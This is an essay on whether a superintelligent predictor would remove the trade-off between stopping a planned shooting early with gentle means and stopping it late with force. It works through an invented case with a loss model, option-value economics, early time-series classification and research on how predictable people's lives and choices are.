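# Does superhuman prediction remove the choice between stopping a harm early and stopping it late?

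## The choice between stopping a harm early and stopping it late

Preventive intervention means stopping a person before he does harm. Police officers, psychiatrists, teachers and relatives all do it at times, and each has to choose when. Early intervention comes before the person has decided on the harmful act or begun it. Late intervention comes after the decision or during the act, but before the harm. The choice is difficult because the evidence that a person needs stopping is usually weak early on, when an intervener can still use gentle means that burden him little and leave his body, mind and other options intact. By the time the evidence is strong, usually only a few forceful means remain.

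Choosing between stopping a harm early and stopping it late is hard partly because people predict one another poorly and act slowly. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at nearly all thinking tasks, might have neither weakness. If such a system were benevolent, had the power to intervene, predicted people almost perfectly and acted very fast, it might seem to escape the trade-off altogether.

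Threat assessment is the profession that deals with this problem among humans. *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2025), a U.S. Secret Service guide for state and local police, describes three steps: officers identify someone whose behaviour is threatening or worrying, gather information on whether that person poses a risk of violence, and manage the risk with whatever intervention fits.

### Thirty days

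In an invented case, two men, Doyle and Pruitt, ran a building firm together until it failed, and Doyle believes Pruitt cheated him. Thirty days from now, Doyle will try to shoot Pruitt at Pruitt's door unless somebody stops him.

In *Understanding Hunters*, MacGregor and Weston list six steps on what they call the path to intended violence: a grievance, the settled idea that violence is justified, research and planning, preparation, a breach of the target's security, and the attack. For Doyle it helps to divide the end of the path further, because his last few seconds contain a decision, a movement and an injury, and a fast enough intervener could step in between them.

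| When | Stage | What an outsider could know | Means that still have time to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Grievance | Doyle blames Pruitt, as many failed partners do | Mediation, money advice, an offer of help |
| Day 8 | Intention | Nothing, unless Doyle tells someone | Counselling, a frank talk with a friend |
| Day 12 | Plan | Doyle has looked up Pruitt's address and driven past it twice | A visit from a threat assessment team, a warning to Pruitt |
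| Day 20 | Purchase of a weapon | A shop has sold Doyle a pistol, lawfully | A waiting period, safekeeping of the gun, a court order to remove it |
| Day 30, 5 p.m. | Journey | An armed man is driving towards someone he hates | A roadside stop, an arrest, moving Pruitt elsewhere |
| 5.40 p.m. | Final decision | Doyle is at the door with a hand in his coat | A shouted order, officers seizing him |
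| A second later | Movement | His arm is coming up | Physical force |
| Under a second later | Harm | Everything | None; surgeons and courts take over |

The final decision separates stopping a harm early from stopping it late. Doyle forms an intention on day 8, but he can drop it on any later day.

The timing is realistic enough. In an FBI study of active shooters reported by Global News, 77% had planned for at least a week and 46% had acquired their weapons more than a week ahead. Those were mostly public attacks, so the figures fit a private killing only loosely. Real cases are also less orderly than the table. A writer for The Editorial Board (2022) notes that people may skip stages and that preparations can take weeks or years. *Fast Facts*, from the security professionals' association ASIS International, likewise describes a path that people can move along quickly and out of order.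 Someone waiting for Doyle to reach the next stage in the table might therefore find that he had skipped it.

The evidence in the top rows is very weak. The Texas School Safety Center's *School Behavioral Threat Assessment Toolkit* says that many people have fleeting thoughts of violence over a grievance. The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don't kill people, but study suggests options for keeping guns from doing so* reports a 2025 survey of more than 7,000 American adults by Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen. Over 7% had at some time thought of shooting someone, and 8% of that group had taken a firearm to a particular place with a possible shooting in mind. Intervening at the thought would therefore have produced mostly false positives, people predicted to do harm who would not have done it. About 8.7 million adults had the thought within the past year, while Hicks puts the resulting injuries,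 fatal and otherwise, in the tens of thousands. That is at most about one injury for every hundred people who had the thought. Answers to an online survey are a rough measure, but no plausible correction would make a violent thought good evidence against any one person.

A spoken threat is a less reliable sign of danger than one might expect. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, notes that many people who make threats pose none, and some who pose a threat never make one. Psychiatrists know the problem from the Tarasoff case in California, in which a patient named Poddar killed a young woman after telling a therapist that he meant to. *Violent Fantasy, Dangerousness, and the Duty to Warn and Protect* concerns a harder case, which is whether a doctor should warn anyone when a patient describes a detailed fantasy of harming a particular person but states no intention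 of doing so.

Planning is not much easier to recognize from outside. The *TMT First Responder Toolbox* (2023), a guide from the American security agencies NCTC, DHS and FBI, cautions that some activities may be constitutionally protected and insignificant on their own, and become a basis for concern only in combination. Doyle's searches, drives and purchase are all lawful. Lexipol, a company that trains police forces, notes that many cases come up before any crime, when officers may have no grounds for arrest or involuntary commitment to hospital. The law thus limits how much force officers can use according to how much evidence they have. Some doubt remains almost to the end, since a few people decide not to go through with an attack even when it is imminent.

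The gentle means in the middle rows exist. In the Michigan survey, 21% of those who had thought of shooting someone had told another person about it, which gave that person a chance to intervene. Only 7% had given a gun to somebody else for safekeeping, though another 21% would consider it. In Michigan and twenty other states, a court can order the temporary removal of firearms from someone at high risk of using them.

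Options for stopping a harm run out as it approaches, because every means has a lead time, which is how long before the harm it must start in order to work. If the harm falls on day 30, a means with a lead time of *L* days is useless after day 30 − *L*. Suppose mediation needs three weeks, a court order three days and an arrest twenty minutes. These figures are invented, but their order is hardly controversial. Mediation is then possible only until day 9, when Doyle has only just formed his intention and has told nobody. The court order remains possible until day 27, and the arrest until he is nearly at the door. Gentle means take longer because they mostly work by changing what a person wants or has to hand, while force works whatever he wants.

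### Reasons to wait and reasons to go early

Suppose a friend of Doyle's suspects something on day 8 and does nothing yet. She could have any of three reasons for waiting, and better prediction would not affect them equally.

The simplest reason for her to wait is that she may be wrong. More evidence will come, and if Doyle's anger fades, she will have spared him an ugly accusation. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". Waiting has that benefit here only if there is something left to learn.

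She may also think that Doyle can still choose otherwise, and that this matters even if her suspicion is sound. She then has to decide what she owes him, and better evidence does not obviously settle that. The philosopher Saul Smilansky holds that respecting a person as a moral agent includes leaving him the chance to refrain, a "window of moral opportunity" that stays open until the offence.

Stopping a harm early is also harder to justify to other people. Kaiserman points out in *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* that past acts leave records such as fingerprints, DNA and witnesses' memories, while future acts seem to leave none. If officers seize Doyle at the door, anyone can examine the pistol and the doorbell camera footage. But if someone takes away his car on day 8 because of a forecast, Doyle, his lawyer and a judge have only the forecaster's word for it. A successful intervention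 makes this worse, because the murder that would have confirmed the forecast never happens. The judge would face this problem even if the forecaster were always right.

However, early measures can be mild. If Doyle never meant any harm, an offer of mediation takes only an afternoon of his time, so a mistake does little damage. Stopping him at Pruitt's door could mean a bullet in the shoulder, and officers who shoot may well kill him. Acting early also gives Pruitt a safety margin. If a talk with Doyle fails on day 8, there are three weeks left to try something else, but if an officer fails to grab him at the door, it is too late to try anything else. Doyle benefits from early action too, because if somebody talks him round on day 8, he never becomes an attempted murderer.

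### Free choice and the laws of nature

Whether Doyle "can still choose otherwise" depends partly on what free choice is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for incompatibilism* (2003) describes determinism, very roughly, as the claim that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If the claim is true, the state of the world on day 1, including every cell of Doyle's brain, allows only one possible day 30. A predictor with all of that information and enough computing power could in principle work out that he fires. This does not mean that nobody can stop him, because the predictor's own behaviour is among the causes of what happens. The useful prediction is therefore a conditional forecast of what Doyle will do if the predictor does nothing.

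Compatibilism is the view that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) presents the opposing argument using the image of the future as a garden of forking paths. A person acts freely only if he could have taken another path, but under determinism there is only one, so nobody acts freely. Thomas Hobbes held that freedom is doing what one wants with nothing in the way, and Doyle at the door meets that test. Later compatibilists added that a person could have done otherwise in the sense that he would have if he had wanted to. This account has trouble with people who are unable to want anything else. The Encyclopedia's example is a girl who psychologically cannot want to touch a blond dog. She would pick up the blond puppy if she wanted to, but she is plainly unable to. Harry Frankfurt and others gave up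 the requirement and hold that a person can be responsible without having had an alternative. On any of these views, an accurate forecast of the shooting does not reduce Doyle's responsibility for it.

Libertarianism, which here is unrelated to the political doctrine, is the view that people are free and that freedom requires some undetermined choices. Libertarians disagree about how many. Lake's *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment* (2010) describes Robert Kane's version, in which only a few "self-forming" actions are undetermined and the rest follow from the character those actions built. If Doyle made himself vengeful years ago through such choices, Kane could call the shooting free even though Doyle's character now determines it. A stricter libertarian would require the choice at the door itself to be undetermined.

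An undetermined choice is one that the past and the laws of nature leave open until the person makes it. If Doyle's choice is undetermined, two possible worlds can match in every detail until his fingers touch the pistol, with him firing in one and going home in the other. No information about day 1, however complete, would tell them apart. Kaiserman thinks that someone may still be able to know an undetermined choice beforehand. He imagines a driver who has broken the speed limit on the same road every day for twenty years and regards the habit as part of who he is. The worlds in which this man slows down tomorrow are possible but remote, and on a popular theory of knowledge, remote possibilities of error don't prevent us from knowing something. That seems right about the driver, but Doyle has never killed anybody, so there is no such record to go on.

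### If the predictor already knows

Philosophers have argued at some length about a predictor who already knows what someone will do, mostly in connection with prepunishment, which is punishing someone for an offence he has not yet committed but will commit. Christopher New imagined an officer, Ben, who knows that a driver named Algy will speed tomorrow and that it will then be impossible to fine him, and asked whether Ben may fine him today. Smilansky objected that Ben must leave Algy the chance to change his mind. New replied that if Ben knows Algy will not change his mind, leaving him that chance is "an empty gesture". Kaiserman sides with New.

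Prevention differs from prepunishment, which does not stop the offence. Ben is fined but still speeds. Kaiserman sets preventive detention aside because, if it averts the crime, there is no crime to punish. Lake rejects prepunishment but thinks we should prevent the crime if we can. New's reply looks stronger when applied to prevention, because Pruitt's life is at stake and the intervention may be only a well-timed phone call.

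In its strongest form, the claim assumes that the superintelligence knows on day 1 that Doyle will shoot Pruitt unless it acts. Watching Doyle for another twenty-nine days would teach it nothing, so waiting has no option value. Waiting would also make things worse, because the gentler means would one by one become too slow to work and Pruitt's margin of safety would shrink. Doyle would not benefit from the chance to turn back, since he will not take it. On this view, the superintelligence should act at once, by the mildest means that will work.

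This is a serious argument, and it fully answers the friend's worry about being wrong. It answers the concern about Doyle's freedom only if the superintelligence knows what he will choose at the door, and if New is right that a chance nobody will take is not worth leaving open. It doesn't help the judge, who does not know what the superintelligence knows.

It also rests entirely on accuracy, and a superintelligence would be fast as well. Accuracy changes the third column of the table by making the confidence of day 30 available on day 1. Speed changes the fourth column by shortening lead times. If some gentle method could work in the second between Doyle's decision and his shot, late action would no longer have to be violent. The God Machine, a philosophers' thought experiment, alters a would-be killer's mind only at the last moment. Accuracy and speed can favour different policies. A system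 with perfect forecasts and slow methods would have every reason to start on day 1, while one with ordinary forecasts and enormous speed could wait until Doyle reached the door.

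## How much of the case for waiting is uncertainty

Suppose a superintelligence predicts people very well but works no faster than the police. It then differs from the human case only in the quality of its forecasts, and a simple model of the losses is enough to work out how much of the reason for waiting goes away.

### The cost of acting now and the cost of waiting

On day 8 the intervener can talk to Doyle at once, or wait and, if necessary, have officers seize him at Pruitt's door. The choice depends on six quantities. The values below are invented, and only their proportions matter.

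| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that Doyle will try to shoot Pruitt if nobody intervenes | varies |
| *b* | Burden of early action on Doyle | 2 |
| *w* | Extra wrong of stopping Doyle if he would have refrained | 50 |
| *c* | Burden of late action on Doyle | 20 |
| *f* | Failure rate of late action | 0.02 |
| *H* | Harm if late action fails | 1,000 |

Talking to Doyle now causes a loss of *b* whatever he would have done, plus *w* if he would have gone home anyway, so the expected loss is *b* + (1 − *p*)*w*. Waiting causes no loss if he goes home. If he does not, officers try to seize him, which causes a loss of *c*, and with probability *f* they fail and the harm *H* follows. The expected loss from waiting is therefore *p*(*c* + *fH*).

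If Doyle is as likely to shoot as not (*p* = 0.5), acting now has an expected loss of 2 + 25 = 27 and waiting has an expected loss of half of 40, which is 20, so waiting is better. At *p* = 0.9, the expected loss is 7 for acting now and 36 for waiting, so acting early is much better. The two policies have the same expected loss when *p* = (*b* + *w*) / (*w* + *c* + *fH*), which here is 52/90, or about 0.58.

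In the model, early action has its largest advantage when the intervener is certain. At *p* = 1, the loss is 2 from acting now and 40 from waiting. Certainty removes the risk of wronging a man who would have refrained. Apart from the small burden *b*, that risk was the only reason not to act early. Certainty doesn't make the arrest at the door gentler or more reliable.

With perfect forecasts, an intervener also knows whom to leave alone. If fifty of a hundred men in Doyle's position would shoot, the total harm is 2,700 from talking to all hundred and 2,000 from waiting for all hundred. Talking only to the fifty who would shoot reduces it to 100.

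When the intervener is certain, early action is better only because *b* is smaller than *c* + *fH*. If the only early measure available were locking Doyle up for a month, with a burden of 45, waiting would be better even with certainty. The comparison would also change if the intervener were fast enough to make late action gentle and safe.

The model makes two simplifications, one favouring early action and the other favouring waiting. The first is that early action always works, though real mediation sometimes fails. But a failed talk on day 8 still leaves time for an arrest on day 30, so if the prediction is certain, the talk is worth trying as long as it succeeds more than one time in twenty (*b* divided by *c* + *fH*). The second is that officers at the door can always tell what Doyle is about to do, though real officers will sometimes seize one of the few people who would have turned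 back even then.

### Option value

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before making irreversible decisions about land, in Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A planner who replaces the uncertain future value of a forest with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if he isn't averse to risk, because he ignores the chance to learn more before cutting down the trees.

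*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) explains option value using a tract of land that its owner can develop now or later. An owner who waits until the land's future value is clear can choose the better use in each case. On average she gets E[max(preserve, develop)], where E is the average over possible futures. An owner who must decide beforehand can only choose the use that is better on average, and gets max(E[preserve], E[develop]). Option value is the first quantity minus the second. It is never negative, because an owner who waits can still make the choice she would have made beforehand. If the owner already knows the future, there is only one case to average over, so the two quantities are equal and option value is zero.

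Fisher also proves that this quantity is the same as the one in Dixit and Pindyck (1994), a book on when firms should invest. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year. From next year on, it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal odds. At 10% interest, building now is worth $100 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price has gone up is worth $295. If the firm knew that the price would go up, building now would be worth $600 and waiting $591, so it would have no reason to wait. If it knew that the price would fall, it would never build.

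Uncertainty can add a lot to the case for waiting. In McDonald and Siegel's simulations in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), it was best, for reasonable parameter values, to wait until a project's benefits were twice its costs. But unlike a perfect predictor, Dixit and Pindyck's investors always have more to learn, because the information they wait for improves but is never complete.

We can find the option value in Doyle's case by considering an intervener that must make a final decision on day 8 about what officers will do on day 30. We call this waiting blind. Unless Doyle is very unlikely to shoot, the blind plan with the lowest expected loss is to seize him at the door whatever he does there. If he would have gone home, the loss is the burden of the arrest plus the wrong of stopping an innocent man, *c* + *w* = 70.

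| *p* | Acting now | Waiting blind | Waiting and learning | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27 | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 43 | 36 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the rule that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring exceeds the expected value of what it would learn by deferring. Here, the loss from deferring is how much worse it is to wait without learning anything than to act now. At even odds that loss is 28, which is less than the value of learning (the option value) of 35, so the intervener should wait. At *p* = 0.9 the loss is 36 and the option value is 7, and at certainty they are 38 and 0, so it should act now. The two are equal at *p* = 0.58, the same break-even point as before.

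In this model, uncertainty is the only reason to wait. Without the prospect of learning something, acting now would be better at every probability above about 0.05. Below that, the best course is to leave Doyle alone altogether, which isn't really waiting.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He adds that some of the results change when the choice is a matter of degree rather than all-or-nothing. The choice about Doyle is often a matter of degree, since a friend can phone him without accusing him of anything, but this makes no difference if the predictor has nothing left to learn.

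The comparison with land is imperfect, because a planner who waits still has the forest, while mediation is permanently lost after day 9. Pruitt's death would be even more final. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to avoid delay as well as haste, and someone who wants to keep options open may have to act early.

Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that information in Arrow and Fisher's setting arrives with time, whatever the owner decides. Doyle's case also differs in this respect, because a friend who rings him on day 8 may learn more from the call than from a week of watching him.

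How much uncertainty matters also depends on whether the intervener can reverse an early measure. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty has no effect on when a firm invests if the investment is reversible. In Doyle's case, the nearest thing to a reversible measure is one where *w*, the wrong done to a man who would have refrained, is zero. The break-even point then drops from 0.58 to 0.05. It rises to 0.84 when *w* is 200, which might represent a public accusation. A friend with a modest suspicion could justify offering Doyle an afternoon of mediation, so a superintelligence's forecasts would make little difference to that decision. The forecasts would matter much more for measures that are cruel to the innocent.

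### Early classification of time series

Machine-learning researchers study a closely related problem called early classification of time series. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a patient's heart rate over time. A program receives the measurements one by one and has to classify the series, for instance as "deteriorating" or "stable". A later answer is more likely to be right but leaves less time to act.

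Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, score programs by adding up the cost of errors and the cost of delay. In the standard version the cost for one series is

α × (1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right) + (1 − α) × *t*/*T*,

where *t* is the time of the answer, *T* is the length of the series, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much errors matter relative to delay. Take α = 0.8 and a program that is right 70% of the time at the start, 90% halfway through and 95% at the end. Its expected cost is 0.24 if it answers at the start, 0.18 halfway and 0.24 at the end, so it should answer halfway. If it were always right at the start, it would pay nothing by answering at once.

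Renault and colleagues also conclude that a program whose answers are perfect from the first measurement should give them immediately. They add that a program whose answers are random throughout should do the same, because it too gains nothing by waiting. They excluded data that produce either result from their test collection, since neither case poses a real problem of timing.

They then compared nine published methods and three simple baselines on 77 standard datasets. One baseline answers as soon as its estimated probability for the likeliest class passes a fixed threshold. It finished in the top group of four, alongside methods that try to predict future losses. An intervener that acts once *p* passes 0.58 follows much the same rule, and the result suggests that such a simple rule may perform nearly as well as more complex ones.

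The result holds when all errors carry the same penalty and the penalty for delay rises steadily. Doyle's case is different, because missing a murderer is far worse than bothering an innocent man and because delay becomes dangerous towards the end. *Alert* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2025) tested penalties of that kind on 30 datasets. Errors on the rarer class were penalised a hundred times as heavily as other errors, and the penalty for delay rose exponentially. A program that had learned by trial and error when to answer did significantly better than its rivals at α = 0.8. It tended to answer later, and the errors it avoided usually outweighed the added delay. With equal error penalties and a steadily rising delay penalty, the researchers found no significant difference between the methods, so careful timing seems to help most when the penalties are lopsided.

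A more recent paper, *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments* (Renault and Cornuéjols, 2026), tests DQeND, a program that learns both what to answer and when to answer, on artificial series whose character changed during the test. In one run, the researchers gradually added noise until it obscured the signal. Once DQeND was doing little better than guessing, it switched to answering early, since waiting added to its penalty without teaching it anything useful. Its total penalty was 36.2, against 37.9 for the closest rival, a narrow lead over five repetitions. When the researchers instead moved the informative part of the series from the beginning to the end, DQeND learned to wait for it.

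A system's tendency to act early doesn't prove that it has enough information to do so. When the researchers repeatedly reshuffled which patterns belonged to which class, DQeND answered earlier and earlier, although the series were as informative as before. It did worse than a more cautious program, with a penalty of 33.0 compared with 25.8.

The noise experiment distinguishes being certain from having nothing more to learn. Both are reasons to decide now, but an ignorant intervener may well decide to do nothing. If the evidence on Doyle will never be better than a one-in-fifty chance, the best choice in the model is to leave him alone from day 1.

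Researchers disagree about how far these results apply to real life. Wu, Der and Keogh (2021), in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?*, doubt that any of the published methods could work outside the laboratory. They think that researchers have defined the problem too vaguely, and that hidden assumptions will produce many false positives and false negatives. Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2021), in *Early Classification of Time Series is Meaningful*, reply that this criticism rests partly on misunderstandings. The critics have a point here, because benchmark series have a fixed length and a deadline set in advance, and someone deciding when to intervene in Doyle's life has neither. The benchmarks support the logic of the cost model, but they are not evidence that anyone can supply a good value of *p*.

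### An open choice is more than a chance of error

In early classification, every series belongs to a class from the start, and the program just doesn't know which. The cost model treats Doyle the same way. His ability to turn back counts only through (1 − *p*)*w*, the chance that he would have turned back, so it has no effect when *p* = 1.

Someone who shares Smilansky's view will object that it is wrong to cut off a man's choice even if he would have chosen murder. We can represent this objection by adding a loss *k* for closing the choice, whatever Doyle would have done with it. The expected loss from acting now is then *b* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*w*. When the prediction is certain, acting early is still better only if *k* is below 38. How large *k* should be is a moral question about open choices, and we can't answer it by forecasting.

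The result about option value still holds, so if the intervener should wait even when it is certain what will happen, the reason must be a duty to Doyle.

Doyle's choice may also be undetermined, in which case even an ideal predictor might never get beyond *p* = 0.9. Waiting then keeps some option value, because his choice produces new information when he makes it. But at *p* = 0.9 that option value is only 7, while deferring loses 36. An undetermined choice therefore adds little to the case for waiting unless closing off the choice is also a wrong in itself, with a *k* of at least 29.

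### Doyle's burdens and Pruitt's risks

The model also adds up what happens to Doyle and what might happen to Pruitt as if both were sums of money. With *H* at 1,000, one death counts as much as fifty violent arrests, and many people would give it far more weight. Raising *H* to 10,000 lowers the break-even point from 0.58 to 0.19. Such costs are hard to pin down even in industry. Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) observe in *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* that they have to come from experts, are often quite uncertain, and can change after a system is in use. The exact value of 0.58 is therefore unreliable.

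Some people would go further and refuse to weigh one person's burdens against another person's safety at all, because it matters to them who bears each burden. Suppose the intervener faces a hundred men, ninety of whom would shoot. If it acts early, each of those ninety bears a burden of 2 instead of 20, and each of their intended victims avoids a 2% risk of death, which prevents about two deaths in total. The other ten men each bear a burden of 52 instead of nothing. Early action is far better in total, but these people would object that it is worse for those ten, and the same objection applies if there is only one such man in a thousand.

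When the prediction is certain, there are no such men. Acting early reduces the burden on Doyle from 20 to 2 and spares Pruitt a 2% risk of death, so it is better for each of them, and nobody has to decide how many arrests a death is worth. At 90% certainty, the case for acting early does depend on that decision.

If we drop both assumptions, even certainty may not settle the choice between early and late action. Doyle's total is then 2 + *k* for early action and 20 for late action, where *k* is how much closing his choice wrongs him. If *k* is more than 18, early action is worse for Doyle and better for Pruitt, so the intervener has to weigh one man against the other.

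## How close to certainty a prediction about one person can come

The case for acting early against Doyle is strongest when the forecast is almost certain. No method in use today can predict one person's serious decisions weeks ahead with near certainty. Better data and tools might change that, or there may be limits that would hold back a superintelligence too.

### Six outcomes in 4,242 families

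In 2017, hundreds of researchers competed to predict how the lives of American children would turn out (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large US cities, and covered 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables for each, from the child's birth to age nine. Teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, eviction from the family home and the loss of a parent's job. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers withheld the rest to test the predictions. 160 teams submitted valid entries.

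The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average for everyone),

so that 0 means no better than guessing the average and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 sounds better than it is, because it makes the typical error only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A simple model with four variables, three about the mother and one about the child's or family's situation at age nine, did almost as well.

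The entries' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. Every team predicted most families well but did badly on the same few. For eviction, job loss and job training, the errors were large for families that experienced the event and small for the rest. This is discouraging for predicting murder, which is much rarer than eviction.

Some of the same researchers later went to ask the families what the algorithms had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report 114 interviews in 40 families, many of them chosen because the child's grades were far from the best algorithm's prediction. They divide the expected error into two parts:

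E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything measured about the person, and f(X) is the prediction. The first term on the right, irreducible error, is how much outcomes vary among people with identical measurements. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from the true average outcome for those people.

Some of the irreducible error came from events after age nine. A girl called Bella did badly at school after her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. A boy called Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75, because that term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. Other errors came from crude measurement. Hennessey had answered in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but in the interview she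 described fights, neglect and calls to the police.

These stories explain the outcomes in hindsight, and many children who lose a father don't fail at school. The interviews reveal facts that the algorithms lacked, but they can't show that an algorithm with those facts would have predicted correctly. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing variables that they thought would have helped much.

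"Irreducible" also means irreducible with these measurements. A superintelligence that had watched Hennessey at home would have known more than a ticked box on a form recorded. Bella's case is harder because a predictor would have had to foresee her father's death, and so predict both of them. For Doyle, it would have to predict Pruitt, Doyle's friends and anyone who might offer him a job before day 30.

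Learning error doesn't vanish with more data either. Thirty-three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to give everyone alive a different set of answers, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Once a predictor has that much detail about Doyle, no one else matches, so its forecast must rest on some general understanding of how people work.

### Choices in the laboratory

Psychologists have had better results predicting small decisions. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model they trained further on records of more than 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play, that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%.

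Centaur's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each person's actual choice, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original language model 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models for particular tasks 0.56. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice the person made, against 57% for the specialised models. It predicted better than they did in all but one experiment, and it also did well on experiments unlike those in its training. This is a real advance, but 64% is far from certainty, even though Centaur was given each person's earlier choices in the same experiment.

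A bigger model might not help much. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) compares fourteen models of very different sizes trained on the same records. Size did not limit their predictions for the kinds of experiment they had trained on, though larger models did better on unfamiliar kinds. One explanation is that, on familiar tasks, most of the remaining error comes from facts about the participants that the records leave out, or from noise in their choices.

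The 2026 experiments, which removed parts of the instructions to see what such models relied on, suggest that the models use more than statistical patterns in a series of choices. Critics suspect that they pick up those patterns without using the structure of the task. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls writing a simpler program that relied on patterns alone. It guessed whether a user would next press G or H by looking only at what had followed similar runs of letters before, and was regularly right about 70% of the time. Neuroscientists using brain scans were right roughly 60% of the time when they predicted, four or more seconds ahead, which of two buttons a person would press.

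*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The missing mechanism matters less when a forecaster has data on thousands of people in nearly the same situation than it does for Doyle, who has never killed anyone and whose circumstances are particular to him.

### Populations, habits and murders

Predicting a total for a population is much easier than predicting what each member will do. About 450,000 people die by homicide each year, and a forecaster who guessed a similar total for next year would probably be close without knowing who any of the killers would be.

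Habits are also easy to predict, as with Kaiserman's habitual speeder. Aaronson gives another example of an easy prediction, that the head of General Motors will almost certainly not come to work naked. But he also imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks people will choose, and is regularly wrong about the decisions that change their lives. A high average score would hide this failure, because people make everyday choices far more often than they decide whether to kill someone.

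The same problem makes accuracy a nearly useless measure for murder. With 450,000 killers among 8 billion people, a program that predicted every year that nobody would kill anyone would be right about 99.994% of people, but it would miss every murder. The useful measures are how many of the killers a predictor finds and how many innocent people it flags.

### Measurement, chaos and the days in between

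None of these results comes from a superintelligence, and a much better predictor would have much better instruments. It might monitor Doyle's face, messages, sleep and hormones, and perhaps his brain. How much it could learn from these depends on how far ahead it has to predict. A second before the shot, the pistol is out and the nerves in Doyle's arm are already carrying the signal. A day before, the prediction depends on an intention he may not have told anyone about. A year before, the firm may still be doing well, and there may be no grievance to detect.

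A longer wait also leaves more time for unforeseen events. Suppose the predictor understands Doyle perfectly on day 8, but each day brings a 1% chance of something it did not foresee that would make him give up his plan, such as an illness or a call from his sister. The probability that he still shoots on day 30 is 0.99²², or about 80%. For that probability to reach 98%, the chance of such an event must be less than one in a thousand a day. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts of life outcomes to be inaccurate in general, but suggest that forecasts over very short periods, such as one day, may be an exception.

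Chaos makes the distant future even harder to predict, because small measurement errors grow exponentially and eventually make the forecast useless. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2¹⁰ is about a thousand. Nobody knows how fast errors would double in a forecast of a human brain, or how often a small disturbance in the brain changes what a person decides. Such a disturbance is presumably more likely to change the decision of someone who is wavering than of someone who has made up their mind.

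Aaronson points out that one agent can predict another with only somewhat more computing power than the other has, so computing power is a weaker limit than it may seem. He is more interested in the difficulty of getting the information needed for the prediction.

### Whether anyone could copy a brain

The obvious way to get the information would be to scan Doyle's brain in complete detail and simulate what the copy does next. Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics allow such a scan without harming or changing Doyle.

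The possible obstacle is the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, which rules out any machine that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. A quantum bit can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩ or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, so a machine that turns |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ must turn the combination into

α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

Two real copies of the combination would instead be

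α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩.

The two expressions agree only if α or β is zero. Measuring the state first doesn't help, because a measurement gives one bit of information and destroys the rest.

This matters for Doyle only if microscopic details of his brain affect what he does. Aaronson describes how a single particle of light could disturb a few molecules near a channel in one nerve cell. The channel would open, the cell would fire, other cells would fire in turn, and eventually the person would decide differently. Whether this happens, and how long it takes, is an open question.

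Aaronson is interested in Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where there is no reliable way even to state a probability. Ordinary quantum randomness would not be enough for his purpose, because its probabilities are known exactly, even though physicists cannot say when a particular radioactive atom will decay. He suggests that some quantum states from the early universe, which he calls "freebits", might be uncertain in the Knightian sense. They would defeat a predictor only if it could not work out their state from a larger object that it could measure safely. If the state were carried by light from a lamp, for instance, the predictor could study the lamp.

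With ordinary randomness, a perfect scan might give a 90% chance that Doyle will shoot, and an intervener could use *p* = 0.9 in its calculation. With freebits, the intervener might have no trustworthy value of *p* to use.

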